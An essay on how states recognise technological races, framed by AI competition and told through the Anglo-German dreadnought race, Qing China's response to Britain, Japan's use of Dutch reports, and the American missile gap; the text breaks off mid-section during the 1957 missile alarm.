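# Do Rivals Recognise a Technological Race Before It Is Decided?

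## Races, leads and what counts as recognising them

A technological race is a contest in which two or more states each try to reach or keep a lead in some technology because they think being first will bring a lasting gain. Britain and Germany ran one in battleships before the First World War. The United States and the Soviet Union ran several during the Cold War, and politicians now commonly describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between the United States and China. Governments can misjudge such contests in two ways. They may notice a rival's lead too late to respond, or they may spend heavily to win a race in which no rival is competing. Scholars disagree about which mistake is more common and how much either one affects the outcome, partly because they use "race", "lead" and "recognise" to mean different things.

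A state has a technological lead when it can build or use something that matters to power and its rival cannot yet match it. A country that makes the world's best watches has no lead in this sense. A race also requires both states to compete, so one state can stay ahead of another for a century without a race if the state behind makes no effort to catch up. In a false race, one state competes because it believes it is in a race, but its rival is not competing.

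"Technological race" is also a wider term than "arms race", and most scholars prefer it for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found broad agreement that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI, unlike a missile, has uses across the entire economy. In an arms race, each side builds weapons because it fears the other's, which political scientists call the security dilemma. The wider term also covers competition for a prize, as when companies race for a patent that goes to the first to file. One model that Hatz describes combines the two motives and implies that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

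The decision point is the moment after which the trailing state can no longer avoid the main loss, whatever it does. This may come years after the leader first gets the technology, or never. The decision point depends on what one counts as the main loss, and people at the time can usually only guess at when it falls.

### What a state can know, and who has to know it

"They knew" can mean at least four things. A government may know that a technology exists, that a rival is ahead in it, that the rival's lead affects power, or what to do about the lead. Governments often know some of these things without knowing the others. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, Americans already knew that satellites were possible. As Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) point out in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Americans were shocked that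 a country they thought backward had got there first. Armies knew about small camera drones, which anyone could buy in a shop, but had to learn their military value from the war in Ukraine. A hobbyist's quadcopter gives a small unit its own reconnaissance and something close to its own air force.

Knowing what to do is a separate problem. Langan Riekhof and Lin complain that inquiries after a surprise focus on failures of warning, which lets policymakers escape blame for warnings they received but did not act on. Some warnings come too early to hold anyone's attention, and others arrive when policymakers are busy with a more immediate crisis.

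Recognition means that the people who direct a state's resources believe that a rival leads or may soon lead, and that this affects the state's power. They must know more than that the technology exists, but they need not know the right response. The time a government spends looking for one is part of its response.

The phrase "the people who direct a state's resources" matters because different people in a state can recognise a race or a lead decades apart. A customs officer in a port can watch foreign steamers come and go for years before the army takes an interest, and the army can worry for years more before the ruler does. The public may find out before or after all of them. Any date for "recognition" therefore has to specify whose recognition it is. Langan Riekhof and Lin similarly count a surprise as strategic only if it catches a decision maker responsible for policy. Their main example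 is R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It shocked policymakers in Washington, who had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale. It did not shock most AI researchers, who could follow Chinese progress in published papers, so the knowledge was already in the country before policymakers had it.

Whose recognition matters depends on a country's constitution. Newspaper readers hardly matter where a monarch decides alone, but they may matter a great deal where a parliament votes the money.

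### The timing condition

Recognition is only useful if it comes early enough to act on. Three lengths of time settle whether it does, and two of them start with the rival's lead. The recognition lag, *L*, runs from the start of the lead to its recognition. The response time, *R*, is what the state then needs to match the lead or offset it by some other means. The third, *D*, runs from the start of the lead to the decision point. Recognition helps only if

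*L* + *R* < *D*.

A state must recognise the race within *D* − *R* to respond in time. Suppose the decision point is ten years away. A state that needs three years to respond can take almost seven to recognise the race, while one that needs nine must recognise it within a year. A state that needs eleven will lose even if its leaders recognise the race on the first day.

The condition is simple, but its quantities are hard to estimate. Nobody knows *D* in advance. *R* can grow while the trailing state is working, because the leader keeps advancing, and it can shrink if someone finds a cheap way to offset the lead instead of copying it. *L* can be negative if a state learns of a rival's plans before the rival has built anything.

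### HMS Dreadnought

The Anglo-German naval race is a good test case because both sides saw it and the dates are well known. It began with the German navy laws of 1898 and 1900, which Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz designed and Kaiser Wilhelm II backed. Tirpitz wanted two German capital ships (the largest fighting ships) for every three British ones, though he did not expect to rule the seas with such a fleet. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race*, he wanted a fleet dangerous enough to make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power.

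The Royal Navy laid down HMS Dreadnought in October 1905, launched it in February 1906 and had it in service that December. The ship carried ten 12-inch guns, whereas older battleships mixed a few heavy guns with many lighter ones. It could make 21 knots. *The Race with No Finish Line* (Skold, 2023) puts the practical maximum for its predecessors at about 14. For a time only Britain had anything like it, which gave Britain a clear technological lead.

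Germany's lag in recognising the all-big-gun battleship was roughly zero, and perhaps negative. Its naval attaché in London reported early in 1905 that the British were planning a new class of battleship, and in March the Kaiser approved a German design armed only with heavy guns, more than six months before Dreadnought's keel was laid. German designers then kept revising, partly in response to what they heard of British plans. These dates do not fit very well with Skold's account, in which Dreadnought caught Tirpitz so badly off guard that he nearly resigned, and then had to halt his programme and reverse-engineer the British design.

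The response was slower. German yards needed about 42 months to build a ship, or 35 in a hurry, according to Skold's figures. The British had built Dreadnought in about 12. The German government authorised SMS Nassau, its first comparable ship, at the end of May 1906, laid it down in July 1907 and commissioned it in October 1909, 40 months after authorisation. For nearly three years, Britain had a dreadnought, as the type soon became known, and Germany did not. The new German ships were also too big for the Kiel Canal, which joins the Baltic to the North Sea, and Germany finished widening it only in June 1914. If matching Britain meant having a fleet that could move freely between the two seas, the response took eight years.

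Britain was slow to recognise the race, even though the German programme was public and the Reichstag had passed it into law. Britain was fighting the Boer War, the colonial secretary was hoping for an alliance with Germany, and the Admiralty, according to Skold, dismissed newspaper warnings about the German fleet as the work of amateurs. Tirpitz (1920), in *England and the German Fleet*, recalled that the English at first did not take his programme seriously because they doubted that Germany had the money, the technology or the experience. He was defending a failed policy when he wrote that, but the British evidence supports him on this point.

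Some people saw the race early. The First Lord of the Admiralty told the Cabinet in 1902 that Germany was building its navy with a war against Britain in mind. Yet the government later cut its plans for the four years to 1908 from 16 new capital ships to 12, with only two in the last year. In March 1908 Germany raised its rate to four a year. That winter British intelligence suggested that by 1914 there might be 13 German dreadnoughts to 16 British. The Admiralty wanted six new ships, the Treasury's allies wanted four, and the newspapers found out about the argument. The Cabinet settled on four, with four more in reserve, and eventually built all eight. David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, who had led the resistance to the extra ships, were fully convinced only in 1911, after a German gunboat appeared off Morocco.

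By a rough estimate, Britain recognised the race in time, with about two years to spare. If the race began with Germany's naval law of 1898 and Britain recognised it in 1909, the lag was 11 years. Allowing three years to build the ships brings the total to 14. The decision point came 16 years after the start, in 1914, the year in which Britain feared Germany would reach near-parity. These numbers are uncertain, because Germany was threatening a lead in 1898 but did not yet have one, and the 1914 date was a forecast. But they do show how Britain could still respond in time after a decade of inattention, because its yards were fast and its government was willing to raise taxes to pay for the ships, even though this caused a constitutional crisis.

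Germany could do neither. According to 1914-1918-online, when war broke out Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (which were faster and more lightly armoured) built or under construction, and Germany had 26. Germany would have needed 30 to meet Tirpitz's ratio, while Britain needed only 42 to meet its own target of a 60 percent margin over Germany.

By then the German government had largely turned back to its army. Skold calculates that the navy took 66 percent of the growth in German defence spending in 1911, 8.8 percent in 1912 and 1.8 percent in 1913. A Berlin report reprinted in Papers Past's *German Defence* in March 1912 similarly put the navy's share of the coming year's increase at £0.75 million out of £4.85 million. Tirpitz got one more navy law in 1912, but at two or three new ships a year he could not hope to catch up.

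1914-1918-online says the race was decided almost as soon as it started. It adds that clear-headed people in both countries saw this, while German navy leaders still struggled to admit it in 1914. If that is right, Germany's problem was that its leaders had no workable idea of what to do, not that they failed to recognise the race. They knew about the ship, that Britain was ahead and why it mattered.

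Some historians doubt that Britain was running the same race, at least at first. Many specialists on the Royal Navy now argue that France, Russia and the defence of the empire drove British naval building until well after 1906. Skold accepts much of this, and concludes that a few officials were worried by 1901 or 1902 but that a consensus formed only at the end of the decade. The disagreement changes the estimate of Britain's lag in recognising the race by some years, but not who won.

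### Four combinations

A contest can be real or absent, and leaders can believe in it or not. That gives four cases.

| | Leaders believe in a race | Leaders see no race |
|---|---|---|
| **A rival is competing or pulling ahead** | Britain and Germany after HMS Dreadnought | Qing China before the Opium War |
| **No rival is running** | The American "missile gap" of the late 1950s | Britain and the United States Navy before 1914 |

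Qing China does not quite fit the definition of a race. A court that has not noticed a rival's lead cannot be trying to close it, so Britain had a lead over China but the two were not strictly in a race. The missile gap is the standard example of a false race. American experts feared a Soviet lead in long-range missiles when the Soviet Union had four and the United States about forty. Some episodes, such as the atomic bomb, belong in more than one cell. American scientists began work on the bomb because they feared a German project that never became a serious effort.

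The last cell, where there was no race and nobody feared one, is the hardest to fill. Britain and the United States are a weak example. Both were building dreadnoughts, and British designers copied the gun layout of the first American one, USS South Carolina. Yet after 1909 Britain measured its fleet against Germany alone, and neither the British nor the American navy seems to have been building to beat the other. Few people write books about such cases, so any count of famous cases will make governments look worse at recognising races than they are.

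There are three competing views of what the cases show. The first is that states learn of a race by losing it. Its classic example is Qing China, where its best-known proponent is the historian John King Fairbank, who described a court that grasped Western power only through repeated defeat. The second is that states imagine races too readily, as Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The third is that recognition seldom decides the outcome. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers the most developed recent version of this view, arguing that the outcome depends on diffusion, meaning how widely a technology spreads through an economy after its invention.

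## The view that states learn of a race by losing it

Fairbank's example of a state that learned only by losing is China under the Qing dynasty (1644–1912). The Qing court received its first British embassy in 1793 and refused its requests. In 1842, Qing envoys signed a peace treaty aboard a British warship. In the standard account, the court believed it had nothing to learn about British power, so it learned almost nothing in the 49 years between those events.

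George Macartney led the embassy. European merchants could then trade only at Guangzhou (Canton), and only with a few licensed Chinese firms. The British government and the East India Company wanted better terms. Macartney brought gifts that he hoped would show off British skill, including a planetarium and a model of the warship Royal Sovereign. The Qianlong emperor accepted them as tribute. He wrote to George III that China already possessed all things and had "no use for your country's manufactures".

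Fairbank and his co-author Teng Ssu-yü made this letter famous among students with their textbook *China's Response to the West* (1954). They argued that the court could deal with foreign states only as tributaries. It therefore saw a king who sent ingenious machines as just another tributary, and on this view only a lost war could have changed its mind.

This argument is stronger than it may sound, because a lead in weapons is hard to judge until somebody uses them. An official who suspects that the forts are useless gains little by telling the emperor, and an emperor whose armies usually win has little reason to ask. The Qing even had a small early test of their defences in September 1834, when two British frigates forced their way past the forts below Guangzhou during a quarrel over the status of Lord Napier, a new British trade official. The Daoguang emperor, Qianlong's grandson, complained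 that his forts could not drive off two ships. His officials repaired the forts and added heavier guns of the old kind.

### What the British brought in 1840

The war began over opium, which British merchants bought in India and sold in China against Chinese law. In 1839 the imperial commissioner Lin Zexu seized and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of it at Guangzhou. The British government sent a fleet to demand compensation, and many of the troops came from India. In July 1840 the fleet attacked Zhoushan, an island off the port of Ningbo, and silenced its defences in nine minutes.

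The most famous British ship of the war, the Nemesis, arrived that November. It was a 184-foot iron paddle steamer belonging to the East India Company, but it needed only about six feet of water, so it could go up creeks too shallow for a sailing warship. It also did not have to wait for the wind. On 7 January 1841 it steamed into a shallow bay near the mouth of the Pearl River, where a squadron of Chinese war junks lay at anchor. One of its rockets hit a junk's powder store and blew up the junk and its crew. The British captured the nearby forts the same day without losing a man.

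Steamers were at least as useful when they served as tugs. In the summer of 1842 they towed the big sailing warships up the Yangzi to Zhenjiang, where the river meets the Grand Canal, which carried much of Beijing's grain. Once the British had taken Zhenjiang and anchored off Nanjing, the court agreed to open five ports, cede Hong Kong and pay 21 million silver dollars.

In a passage from *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Why did the British surpass China in matters military?*, the historian Tonio Andrade argues that industry was only part of the British lead. Steam power helped with guns as well as ships, since the British used it to bore cannon and mix gunpowder. But Andrade gives as much weight to experimental science, which European armies had been applying to gunnery since the mid-1700s.

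The key experiment was simple. In the 1740s the English mathematician Benjamin Robins fired musket balls into a heavy block that hung like a pendulum, and measured how far it swung. The swing gives the block's speed just after impact, *V*. If the ball has mass *m* and the block has mass *M*, the ball's own speed was

*v* = (*M* + *m*)*V* / *m*.

Nobody had been able to measure this reliably before. With it, gunners could work out how much the air slowed a ball and how large a charge they needed, and designers could make lighter guns that hit as hard. The same line of research improved gunpowder, rockets and explosive shells. A Qing visitor to a British ship could have counted its guns, but looking at them would not have shown him any of this.

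Drill was less clearly a British lead. Vries (2017), in *The Age of Gunpowder*, a review of Andrade's book, accepts Andrade's evidence that Chinese armies had drilled continuously since at least the 1300s and had long used volley fire. British and Indian regiments did have recent practice, and better muskets than the matchlocks that most Qing soldiers carried. But rain could cancel the advantage in muskets. In May 1841 a thunderstorm outside Guangzhou soaked the flintlocks of a company of Indian infantry, and villagers with spears surrounded the soldiers. Marines with new percussion muskets, which fired in the rain, rescued them.

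### The orders of 1793

The British had a large lead by 1840, but it is less certain that the Qing court had ignored them until then. Harrison (2017), in *The Qianlong Emperor's Letter to George III*, used a collection of more than 600 documents on the Macartney embassy that the First Historical Archives in Beijing published in 1996. Most concern travel and gifts. Only eight discuss the kowtow, the ritual of kneeling and touching the forehead to the ground that later writers often blamed for the embassy's failure. Several of those are just reprimands to an official for imagining that Macartney should kowtow to him.

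The correspondence changed at the end of September 1793, when the emperor read a Chinese translation of Macartney's requests. The British wanted a permanent ambassador in Beijing, more ports, lower taxes, one of the Zhoushan islands and a piece of land near Guangzhou. The emperor threw out a formulaic reply that his officials had drafted and gave personal instructions for a new one, which rejected the requests one by one. The remark about manufactures comes from the opening of the new reply.

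Just before the embassy left Beijing, the emperor sent instructions to the governors of the coastal provinces through the Grand Council, his inner circle of ministers. "England is stronger and fiercer than the other countries in the Western Ocean," he warned them, and it might make trouble now that he had refused its requests. He told the governors to strengthen their defences and plan how to keep the British off the islands around Zhoushan and Macao. He also wanted to give the British no excuse for war, so customs clerks at Guangzhou had to stop extorting money from foreign merchants, and the customs superintendent was not to raise duties at all.

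The governors reported what they had done. Troops paraded along Macartney's route south to impress the British, who noticed the soldiers but thought little of their artillery. The emperor pressed his officials to get HMS Lion, the embassy's warship, away from Zhoushan, which became the British fleet's first target 47 years later. Two senior officials kept Macartney hopeful with talk of future trade negotiations while granting none of his demands.

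Harrison traces the picture of an ignorant court to how historians obtained the documents. The letter to George III was little known until 1914, when two British writers, Edmund Backhouse and John Bland, included it in a best-selling history of the Qing court. By then the dynasty had fallen. The Chinese scholars who took charge of its archives in the 1920s wanted to explain why it had deserved to fall. From late 1927 one of them, Xu Baoheng, edited a first volume of documents, including 47 on the embassy.

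Xu worked from the Grand Council's files because the museum had not yet opened the palace files, which held much of the emperor's secret correspondence on defence. This only partly explains the slant. Xu ended his selection with the letter to George III and left out the order to the governors, written a few days later, although it was also in the Grand Council's files. He included three of the eight documents on the kowtow. Kowtow documents made up about 6 percent of his selection, compared with about 1 percent of the collection published in 1996. He had just bought a Chinese translation of Macartney's diary, in which Macartney worries about ceremony throughout.

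The editors gave readers no hint of how much they had left out, though they invented nothing and Harrison does not accuse them of writing propaganda for the state. Fairbank wanted to tell the Chinese side from Chinese archives, so he depended on what the editors had released. He and Teng then shortened the letter for their textbook and dropped its references to the main British demands. Without those references, the emperor's refusal to hand over an island looks like a rejection of the industrial revolution.

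Chinese readers once had a different account. In 1838 and 1839, just before the war, official works on Guangdong's sea defences and customs printed some of the emperor's sterner instructions about the British. These works treated the embassy as a matter of defence, as did a Chinese history of foreign relations published in the 1890s.

### A dangerous power of unknown size

Harrison's evidence refutes the claim that the court saw no threat, but it does not show that the court recognised a British lead. The emperor judged England the strongest Western country, though he did not say it was stronger than China. His orders make sense only if he thought alert governors, forts and honest customs clerks could contain it. He expected the British to try to seize an island but did not expect them to reach Nanjing. Harrison describes the court's knowledge of British expansion as extremely limited.

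In fairness to him, much of the later lead did not yet exist. In 1793 Britain had steam engines in its mines and mills, but no steam warships. Macartney already thought that a few British frigates could destroy China's coastal shipping in a few weeks. Yet he advised patience, as *Going to War against the Middle Kingdom?* points out, because a war would deprive Britain of its tea, its raw silk and a market for its woollens, and would hurt India even more. British attitudes hardened only after a second embassy in 1816, when the Jiaqing emperor ordered Lord Amherst out of Beijing within hours of his arrival. Several members of that embassy concluded that firmness worked better in China than courtesy.

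A perfectly informed Qing observer in 1793 would have reported that Britain had a strong navy and a government that did not want to fight. That report would have been right at the time but badly out of date within a generation. The court needed a way to notice that British power was growing, and how fast.

The Qing state was not well organised to piece together what its officials knew about the British. *From Frontier Policy to Foreign Policy* (Mosca, 2013) examines how the Qing gathered intelligence about British India. Officials on the coast, in Tibet and in Xinjiang in the far north-west each ran their own frontier policy with their own informants, and they had no common name for the British. According to The Record, a Nepali magazine, Tibetans called the British in India Farangi, from an old word for the Franks, and this became Pileng in Chinese. Coastal officials used a different name,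 taken from the word "English". An official reading about the Pileng in Tibet therefore had no obvious reason to connect them with the merchants at Guangzhou.

This mattered because much of Britain's power in Asia came from India, which supplied soldiers, opium revenue and a base for the fleet. The British looked like troublesome traders with good ships from Guangzhou and like one more ambitious Indian power from Tibet. Only someone who combined the two reports would have recognised an empire. Mosca finds that by the mid-nineteenth century, Qing officials and scholars had combined these partial accounts into one view of the world and begun to form a single foreign policy. But according to a review of the book in the *Journal of Asian Studies* (2014), the government did not see British India as a credible threat before the conflict became a war.

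This was an organisational failure more than a cultural one. Harrison cites later work in which Mosca argues that Qing officials knew they were part of a world trading system in which Britain and Russia were major players. They still dealt with each foreign country through a single frontier because the dynasty's institutions worked that way. If Mosca is right, the information the court needed was already in the empire by 1840, but spread across different offices.

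Andrade explains the gap differently in *Ways of War*, arguing that China kept pace with the West or stayed ahead for centuries after Europeans got gunpowder. This contradicts the old view that China fell behind soon afterwards. The gap began to open only in the mid-1700s. By then, the Qing had destroyed their most dangerous enemies, the Zunghars of Central Asia, and for about eighty years they faced no war serious enough to force them to innovate. European states spent many of those years fighting each other.

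Vries disagrees, and his objection counts against the idea that states learn by losing. The Qing did fight during the long peace, and they often did badly. Four expeditions into Burma in the 1760s were a disaster, an invasion of Vietnam in 1788–89 went poorly, and a campaign in Nepal a few years later was unimpressive. In 1809–10 the government had to ask the British and the Portuguese for help against pirates. None of this led to reform, and military spending even fell in the first half of the nineteenth century. Vries partly blames negligence and arrogance.

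Andrade can reply that none of these wars threatened the dynasty, and this seems the best way to reconcile the two. A government learns from a defeat only if the defeat is too large and too close to explain away. An emperor could lose men and money in a failed expedition to Burma, then call it off and report a success.

### Twenty years of delay

The defeat of 1842 was much larger than these, and some Chinese observers drew conclusions from it at once. Lin Zexu had already bought foreign guns and a foreign merchant ship and ordered translations of Western books and newspapers. In June 1842, the British captured Chinese paddle boats at Wusong, near Shanghai. Their builders had copied the visible parts of the British steamers and put men inside to turn the wheels.

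Lin passed his translations to his friend Wei Yuan, a scholar and official, who used them for an illustrated geography of the maritime countries that first appeared in the 1840s. According to Asia Society, Wei concluded from the war that China lacked the technical and tactical knowledge to fight Western armies, and that its diplomats understood too little of international politics. They might, for example, have sought American or French support against Britain. Wei recommended building an arsenal and a shipyard near Guangzhou with the help of foreign craftsmen. His advice is often summed up in a line from the book, that China should learn the foreigners' best skills to control them.

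The government did not take the advice. Large-scale production of modern weapons began only in the 1860s, with an arsenal at Shanghai in 1865 and a naval yard at Fuzhou the following year. By then, the Taiping Rebellion had killed millions and nearly brought down the dynasty, and Britain and France had fought a second war against China. In 1860 their troops occupied Beijing and burned the emperor's Summer Palace.

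The delay arose partly because the war of 1839 to 1842 never reached Beijing. The emperor followed it through reports from commanders who had reason to lie, so he could lose a battle without finding out. In May 1841 Yishan, who commanded at Guangzhou, paid the British six million dollars to spare the city, but told the emperor that the foreigners had begged to be allowed to trade.

The treaty also did less damage to China than it later seemed to. China was already trading with foreigners and now did so at four more ports. Hong Kong was a small island. A minister in Beijing could reasonably see the settlement as buying off troublesome people on the coast, which Chinese governments had done before. The rebellion that broke out in 1850 was a much more urgent danger.

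The technology was also hard to copy. A steam engine needs a cylinder round and smooth enough for a piston to fit tightly, so its builders need precise boring machines and lathes. They also need good iron and workers who can follow technical drawings. Chinese craftsmen were highly skilled metalworkers, but they had not developed these tools. A Chinese yard could not have built a Nemesis in 1843, even for a minister who had read Wei Yuan and believed him.

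When the government did act, it may have misunderstood what it was trying to match. Paine (2017), in *Imperial failure in the industrial age*, argues that Chinese leaders from 1861 to 1895 saw the problem as one of military technology. They imported a great deal of it but missed the civilian institutions behind Western power. Paine thinks the government understood the threat from the sea only after 1900, in the dynasty's last decade. Vries reaches a similar conclusion from the state's budget. The new weapons were not bad, but the state collected far less revenue for its size than Japan or the Western powers did, and it kept supporting hundreds of thousands of nearly useless soldiers. It lost a war to Japan in 1894–95 because its forces fought poorly and had no unified command.

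Even if Beijing had understood the steamers as soon as the Nemesis reached China in November 1840, it could not have matched them before the war ended 21 months later. As a rough comparison, Germany took 40 months to put its first dreadnought into service, even with modern shipyards.

The older lead in artillery and sailing warships gave the Qing much more time to respond. If it opened around 1760, they had about 80 years before the British used it against them. The arsenals of the 1860s had still not made the state able to win a war 30 years later. If an effective response took at least that long, the court would have had to recognise the lead by about 1810, before the Amherst embassy and well before any steamer reached its coast. Qianlong's orders of 1793 came early enough, but they were to guard the coast, and he gave none to find out how the British made their guns.

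This calculation takes 1842 as the decision point, but one can argue for a later date. The dynasty lasted another 70 years. If the main loss was China's position as the leading power in East Asia, it came in 1895. By then Chinese officials had known about the Western lead in weapons for at least a generation, so late recognition explains the defeat of 1842 better than that of 1895.

### Japan's free warning

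Japan had the chance to learn from China's defeat without suffering its own. The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government in Edo (now Tokyo), allowed very little foreign trade. The only Europeans it admitted were the Dutch, and only at Nagasaki, but it used this trade to stay informed about events abroad. Matsukata explains in *From the Threat of Roman Catholicism to the Shadow of Western Imperialism* that the shogunate made foreign news a condition of Dutch trade from 1641 and demanded it in writing from 1666.

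Chinese captains also had to report, so officials could compare their news with that of the Dutch. In 1683 the Nagasaki magistrate learned from ships from Siam that Chinese troops had taken control of Cambodia. He was angry that the Dutch had not mentioned it, and from the next year they were more careful. The accounts of Qing intelligence describe no similar office that collected news from rival suppliers and checked their reports against each other.

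From 1840 the Dutch colonial government in Batavia (now Jakarta) added a special report. According to the University of Tokyo's *Tell us of the Opium War* (2013), it covered only the Opium War at first, then other countries as well from 1846. The shogunate was keen enough to order Nagasaki to forward the Dutch originals along with the translations.

The news soon changed the shogunate's policy. An 1825 order, translated in Macmillan's *An Edict of Expulsion, 1825*, required people on the coast to fire on any foreign ship that approached. In July 1842 Pieter Bik, the head of the Dutch trading post, reported that Britain planned to send ships to force open Japan's ports after the war in China. On 28 August the shogunate withdrew the order and told officials to supply visiting ships with firewood and water. Matsukata (2011), in *King Willem II's 1844 Letter to the Shogun*, thinks Bik's news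 was probably the immediate cause. The shogunate had therefore adjusted to the result of the war a day before Britain and China signed the treaty that formally ended it.

Mizuno Tadakuni, the leading minister, wanted to avoid a fight, but he also hoped to gain time to strengthen the coastal defences, according to an article in the Dutch historical journal *Bijdragen en Mededelingen betreffende de Geschiedenis der Nederlanden*. Japan could then negotiate from a better position and perhaps escape China's fate. The plan was sensible but failed for political reasons. Matsukata notes that two conservative officials, Torii Yōzō and Izawa Masayoshi, brought down the gunnery expert Takashima Shūhan on false charges to obstruct Mizuno's defence policy. Mizuno lost office in 1843.

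The following year King Willem II of the Netherlands wrote to the shogun. He described how industry had changed Europe and how steamships had shortened distances, warned that Britain would risk war for markets, and advised the shogun to relax his laws against foreigners. The Qing court had lacked this kind of information about the pace of change. The shogunate replied in 1845 that ancestral law forbade it to open diplomatic relations, and asked the king not to write again.

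Matsukata argues from Dutch government files that Willem's letter was mainly meant to find out whether Japan intended to open its ports to others, because the Dutch wanted to keep their monopoly. Historians had previously treated the letter as an act of friendship. Izawa, by then the magistrate at Nagasaki, suspected something of the kind. In a letter that appears to be his, he complained that the Dutch were sly and always said the same things about their enemies. He had good reason to be suspicious, because heads of the trading post had for years exaggerated the British threat and offered themselves as Japan's protectors in the hope of better terms. The warning in Willem's letter was true, but the Dutch would have given it even if Japan had faced no threat.

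Reports also lost information on the way to Edo. The University of Tokyo's account mentions that the interpreters had to translate "treaty" and "colony" without having met the words before. Matsukata adds that Dutch managers and Japanese interpreters at Nagasaki sometimes altered or withheld news. The interpreters often understood the world better than their superiors. When the shogunate instructed the Dutch in 1843 to make the British obey a ban on surveying Japan's coast, Bik thought this was impossible, and the interpreters told him privately that the order was absurd.

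Warnings of an American expedition were more specific. In 1852 Jan Donker Curtius, the new head of the Dutch post, arrived with a draft treaty for Japan and the power to negotiate. That year's special report included rumours that Commodore Matthew Perry was coming with a squadron. Perry appeared off Edo in July 1853 with four ships, two of them steamers. *Tokugawa Foreign Relations* describes the shogunate as in turmoil, although the shogunate had turned away two American warships only seven years before.

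The shogunate asked the country's lords for advice, and MIT Visualizing Cultures publishes translations of two letters from the debate. One writer wanted Japan to train a navy in secret so that its people could see conditions abroad for themselves instead of relying on Dutch reports. He admitted that panic had taken hold. His opponent, in *Black Ships & Samurai, Lesson Seven, Letter #01*, gave a numbered list of reasons never to choose peace, and warned that commoners would ask what all the gun emplacements had been for. Japan had therefore prepared a little, but guns on the shore could not stop steamers from cutting off Edo's food supply, much of which came by sea.

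China's defeat had therefore cut Japan's recognition lag almost to nothing, but it had done little to improve Japan's response. Eleven years passed between the edict of 1842 and Perry's arrival, and the shogunate used few of them to arm. To pay for a navy, it would have had to tax the lords it had spent two centuries keeping weak, or loosen its control over them. China's defeat could not settle the argument in Edo over whether to arm, because each side could find support in it. Reformers took the Opium War as proof that Japan needed Western guns, while conservatives could answer that China's troubles had begun with contact with foreign merchants.

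The warning still had some value. In March 1854 the shogunate signed a treaty opening two ports, without fighting a war it would have lost. The wider commercial treaties of 1858 were unfavourable to Japan, but Japan ceded no territory under them. It also rearmed sooner after its own shock than China had. A naval school with Dutch instructors opened at Nagasaki in 1855. In the mid-1850s Japanese publishers brought out many editions of Wei Yuan's geography, a book that had so far had little effect on policy in Beijing.

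Japan also had an easier opponent, which complicates the comparison. Perry had a few ships and no orders to conquer, and Matsukata notes that British interest in East Asia declined after 1850. Foreign guns could reach Edo from the first day but could not reach Beijing until 1860. If distance from the fighting explains why the Qing were slow, proximity may explain Japan's speed just as well as the Dutch reports do.

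Evidence from within Japan also suggests that reading about a defeat teaches less than suffering one. In 1863, more than twenty years after the first Dutch reports on the Opium War, the domain of Chōshū began firing on foreign ships. It stopped after ships from four Western countries destroyed its batteries the next year. In August 1863 a British squadron burned much of Kagoshima, the capital of the Satsuma domain. Two years later Satsuma secretly sent a group of students to Britain.

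## The view that states see races that do not exist

In the late 1950s many Americans firmly but wrongly believed that the Soviet Union led in missiles. Belfield and Ruhl, who study catastrophic risks, use this supposed missile gap to argue that false races are a serious danger in themselves. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists they call the resulting crash programmes "mistaken sprints". Their other main example is the American effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany.

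The people behind both sprints were among the most able of their generation, and they meant well. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, in the late 1950s to work on preventing nuclear war. In his memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, he recalled working seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there. He did not join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect. In 1961 he learned that the Soviet missile force he had been working to deter hardly existed.

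Belfield and Ruhl think this sprint hastened the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. They do not say that every sprint is mistaken, or that every mistaken sprint does harm.

### From bombers to missiles

The missile gap grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers, which the journalist Fred Kaplan describes in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the affair. In 1954 American attachés in Moscow watched a rehearsal for the May Day air show and saw 12 to 20 long-range bombers of a new type, which the Americans called the Bison. At another show in July 1955 they counted 28. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many as it flew, and estimated future production from the size of the factory. In 1956 officials forecast that within four or five years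 the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. Congress added about $900 million to the Air Force's budget that year.

CIA economists found the mistake by reading tail numbers in photographs. The Air Force thought the factory built Bisons in batches of ten, but the photographs showed only planes with numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34. The dates of manufacture also left no time to build the planes in between. The factory was therefore building in batches of five, and its output was about half the estimate. The Soviet Union built only 93 Bisons in all, while the American bomber fleet grew to more than 2,500.

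This should have made the analysts doubt their picture of Soviet intentions. They had arrived at 500 partly by asking how many bombers the Soviet Union would need to attack the United States successfully, and had assumed that it would build them. The Soviet missile tests then allowed them to keep that assumption. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence changed "bombers" to "missiles" and kept the number.

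*The Soviet ICBM Program*, a declassified CIA forecast from December 1957, fits his account. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The forecasters measured Soviet progress towards a "substantial" force, which they defined as 500 ICBMs. They admitted that this definition was arbitrary.

### The alarm of 1957

The Soviet Union first tested an ICBM on 21 August 1957 and announced its success five days later. It launched Sputnik on 4 October and a much heavier satellite on 3 November. The December forecast was that it would have up to ten ICBMs by some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or three years after the first ten. The CIA and the other agencies had evidence of only four launches from the new test range, two of which had carried the satellites. The Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence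 thought the other two had probably been satellite tests as well, and that the real ICBM tests had not yet begun.

Four days after the Soviet Union launched its second satellite, a committee of outside experts gave President Eisenhower a secret report on how to protect Americans from nuclear attack. *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (Security Resources Panel, 1957) is usually called the Gaither Report, after the committee's first chairman. The panel had consulted more than ninety specialists and had access to secret intelligence. It concluded that the Soviet Union had probably overtaken the United States in ICBM development and that the threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960. The report's closing section warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) on the ground.

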